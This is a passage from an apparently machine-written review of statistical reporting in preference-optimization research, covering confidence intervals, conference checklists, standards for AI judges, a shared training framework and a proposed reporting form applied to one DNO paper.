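The simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the normal approximation behind the ordinary interval is least accurate near those extremes. At a true win rate of 50%, the ordinary interval with 100 prompts contains the true rate 94.3% of the time. For a model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the ordinary interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6% and the Wilson interval from 50.2% to 69.1%. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts per dataset. At win rates like theirs, the choice of formula matters much less than the width of the interval, which is almost 20 points with either formula.

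The Wilson interval is more useful for very low rates. If we treat the base Mistral model's 1.3% on Arena-Hard as a plain share of wins, the ordinary interval is 0.3% to 2.3% and the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 2.7%. The difference matters when the 1.3% is used as the denominator of a relative gain.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods for comparing two models on the same questions, because the usual intervals were too narrow in that setting too. They accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of questions, so their disagreement with Miller is smaller than their paper's title suggests.

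### What conferences ask for

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist for papers that drew on an earlier reproducibility checklist, among other sources. NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if they leave it out. Several questions in the 2026 version bear directly on preference optimization:

- Do the authors give the training details, including the settings and how they chose them?
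- Do they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the main claims? If so, they should state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors.
- Do they state the computing time of each run, and whether the whole project took more than the reported experiments, for example because of failed ones?

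Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the guidelines list the computation needed for error bars as an acceptable one. In the evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

Two older lists are more specific about tuning. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the range of each hyperparameter, the method of choosing among the values, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a computational linguistics conference, also asks for the criterion used to choose and the validation score for each test result. Honest answers would show that a new method had 24 settings to choose from and its competitor had only one, but neither list requires the searches to be equal.

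Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the growth of the NeurIPS question on error bars. Recht thinks it is useful to check whether a result is stable or varies wildly between runs, but calls the additions of 2023 and 2024 "statistics creep". The objection has some force for preference optimization, because a paper can answer yes to the question by reporting a standard error over prompts, even if each model was trained only once and variation between runs was never measured. If the paper states what its error bars cover, readers can at least notice the omission.

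Only two of the five 2026 papers compared in the first section report an error estimate or a statistical test for their win rates, though the five are illustrations and not a sample. Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% below the right value. If the reported error is half the right value, a gap of one standard error looks like two. Checklists work if more results hold up when someone repeats them, and a rise in the number of papers with error bars would not prove that.

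### Standards for AI judges

The conference checklists barely cover AI judges. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for researchers who use them, divided among five cards. Some would expose problems described earlier by asking for the judge's version, the date of access, the structure of its instructions, and the formula for the final score. They also ask which judges and instructions the researchers tried before choosing one, because a team could keep the judge that favors its own method. For proprietary judges, the cards ask whether the researchers offer an open-source alternative. None of the questions asks for the standard error of a result or how researchers tuned the models they compared.

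Government evaluators have also issued guidance. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. For outside evaluators, it recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and looking for bias in the grader.

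The network's document sensibly recommends always scoring every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader. It says that how strictly evaluators standardize generation settings, such as temperature, should depend on the evaluation's purpose, because a setting that suits one model badly shows little about what that model can do.

A check of a judge has to test more than consistency, because a judge can be consistent by repeating the same mistake. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments. On the benchmark MT-Bench, correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa lowered the judges' agreement scores by 33 to 41 points. Two judges already in commercial use had a reliability above 0.95 when asked again, but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. The judges had very little bias toward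 long answers under the one set of instructions tested, so length may be less of a problem with newer judges than it was with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Li's shared protocol

Li's study of post-training methods proposes that researchers run their methods in a common framework instead of each building their own. Li released the code, a procedure for evaluation and statistical tests, the configuration files for every method and model size, and the raw outputs. The framework contains 51 methods, which share the code for loading models, handling data and training. To add a method, a researcher only has to write its loss function. The tests compare each variant's runs with DPO's and apply a Bonferroni correction.

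Sharing code removes many accidental differences, such as a chat template that only one method uses. Li also published the scores for each seed and for both ways the software parsed the answers, which makes the study easy to criticize. Readers can see that supposedly separate runs had identical scores and that SimPO's rank depends on the parsing method.

The protocol's main weakness is that it fixes the settings as well as the code. Li argues that tuning 20 variants separately would take too many runs and probably wouldn't change the conclusion, since none of them beat DPO significantly. But a result at one setting is weak evidence of how a method would perform at its best setting, and SimPO's β was far from the values its developers used. Giving each method an equal search budget, and using separate prompts to choose the settings, would fix this while keeping the shared code. Shared code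 can also spread one mistake across methods. The seed bug affected all five of the methods that Li later retrained at 1.5 billion parameters.

### A reporting form

A win rate can also rise while the model gets worse at other things, and most of these standards don't address this. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with a version of DPO that collects new preference pairs during training. When a weak judge labeled the pairs, win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

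Their results also show that a team that trains a model only once can miss a large loss in accuracy. In one set-up with the small model Gemma-2B, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Three runs would produce roughly those figures if two stayed level and one lost about 28 points.

The requirements in the form below come from published standards and from the failures described so far. Those marked "Inference" are based on the failures alone.

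| What the paper should state | Failure it would expose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, opponent, judge version and instructions, rule for ties | Results that share a benchmark's name but aren't comparable | Chehbouni and colleagues; opponent and ties: inference |
| Decoding settings for each method, and the reason for them | A lead that comes from the temperature | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; reason: inference |
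| Range of settings, number tried per method, and data used to choose | An untuned competitor, or a choice made on the test prompts | *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*; NAACL; number per method: inference |
| Score of every training run, and a check that the seeds had an effect | A lucky run, or one run counted several times | Li |
| Gap in points for every starting model, with its paired standard error | A gap due to noise, or an average that hides losses | Miller; every starting model: inference |
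| Both raw and length-controlled gaps, and average answer lengths | A lead that depends on the length correction | Inference |
| Smallest gap the experiment could detect | A finding of "no difference" from too small an experiment | Miller |
| Number of methods and variants tried, including unreported ones | A winner by luck | Li for the correction; unreported ones: inference |
| Agreement between judge and people, separately for each method | A judge that favors one method | Fiedler |
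| Any part the judge played in making the training data | A judge that favors models trained on its own output | Inference |
| Win rate of one training run against another run of the same method | A faulty pipeline, or errors that are too small | *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares two samples from one model; training runs: inference |
| Results on tests that don't use the judge | A win rate that rises while other abilities decline | Oh and colleagues |
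| Saved answers, input tokens and verdicts | A result nobody can check once the judge is gone | Li for raw outputs; input tokens: inference |

Comparing two runs of the same method takes little extra work if the runs already exist. The win rate should average 50% across many such pairs, and the spread of individual pairs around 50% shows how large a gap can appear without any difference in method.

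### The form applied to one paper

The re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) by Tsai and colleagues is a good test, because they report more than most teams do.

| Part of the form | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Judge and opponents | GPT-4o as judge, two opponents, and a warning that the set-up is not the default |
| Search for settings | Two learning rates per experiment; the data used to choose between them is not stated |
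| Training runs | One per configuration, all with the same seed |
| Error of the gap | A standard error for each raw win rate, which is not enough for a paired comparison |
| Raw and length-controlled rates | Both, against both opponents |
| Judge's part in the training data | GPT-4o wrote and rated answers, as the abstract points out |
| Saved outputs | Some exist, since the team later calculated statistics from them |

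The missing repeat runs matter most. The scores of the three full DNO runs on Llama, which used slightly different configurations, have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If repeat runs of each method varied that much, DNO's 8.3-point lead over DPO would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

Other results in the paper suggest much less variation. When Tsai and colleagues varied the required score gap between the answers in a pair from 1 to 5, the win rates differed by at most 2.4 points. If those five runs differed only by chance, their standard deviation was about 1 point, and DNO's lead over DPO would be almost six standard errors. The larger spread among the three full runs probably comes from differences in the scripts and configurations. But because every run used the same seed, neither spread properly measures the variation between seeds. Repeating the main DNO and DPO runs with a few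 different seeds would show whether DNO's lead is larger than that variation.

The form also changes how to read the smaller effects. The paper reports that varying the number of sampled answers per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. Even with a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing two single runs can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 4 points. The experiment therefore suggests that the number of samples has no large effect, but it can't rule out a 2-point one. The effects of 6 to 10 points from removing whole parts of the method are much better supported.

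If the saved outputs include the judge's verdicts, Tsai and colleagues could fill in the paired error on the form without new training or judging. The rest of the form requires new experiments, and GPT-4o will soon be unavailable for them.

### Costs and objections

Small groups may not be able to afford repeated runs. Li's study cost about $705 in total, at $3 per GPU-hour, but it mostly used small models and needed no paid judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B runs each took three to six hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $72 to $144 at the same price. Ten runs each of a new method and DPO would then cost about $1,400 to $2,900. Ten runs of every combination in a table with nine methods and four starting models would cost $26,000 to $52,000. A reasonable compromise is to repeat only the comparison that supports the main claim and present the rest of the table as exploratory.

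Training more models also means collecting more judgments. Twenty models need 16,100 judgments on AlpacaEval 2 and 94,000 on a set of 4,700 prompts. The analysis itself takes little work, because the software library *evalci* (2026) runs paired tests, computes clustered standard errors and corrects for multiple comparisons on the output of standard evaluation programs. Reporting checklists also take time to complete, and their requirements overlap. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds its own checklist for papers that use AI judges, which a team might have to complete alongside the NeurIPS checklist and the 45 questions from Chehbouni and colleagues.

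Strict corrections can hide real improvements. In Li's comparison of 20 variants, neither ORPO's lead over DPO nor DPOP's was significant after the Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, instead of the chance of any false positive. With that limit at 5%, SimPO's deficit is still the only significant difference. At 10%, both leads are significant too. (The seed bug makes the underlying p-values doubtful in any case.) So the conclusion that no variant beats DPO depends partly on how many false positives one will accept. A team with one new method can avoid most of this problem by naming its main comparison in advance, which then needs no correction.

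A team can also follow these standards without making its results more reliable. Before Li found the seed bug, the study had several seeds per method and standard deviations of zero, and a reviewer using a checklist would have marked the seed requirement as met. Similarly, a team can report a search over 24 settings for a competing method when all of them are far from the good ones. Published ranges and raw scores make such problems easier to find, but someone still has to check them.

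The most serious objection is that better statistics can make a wrong answer look more certain. In the earlier example, people rated method B 4 points below method A, while the judge put it almost 8 points ahead. B's false lead would be about 4 standard errors on 805 prompts and more than 10 on 4,700. The experiment would pass every test of sample size and significance, and only human judgments of both methods' answers would reveal the mistake.
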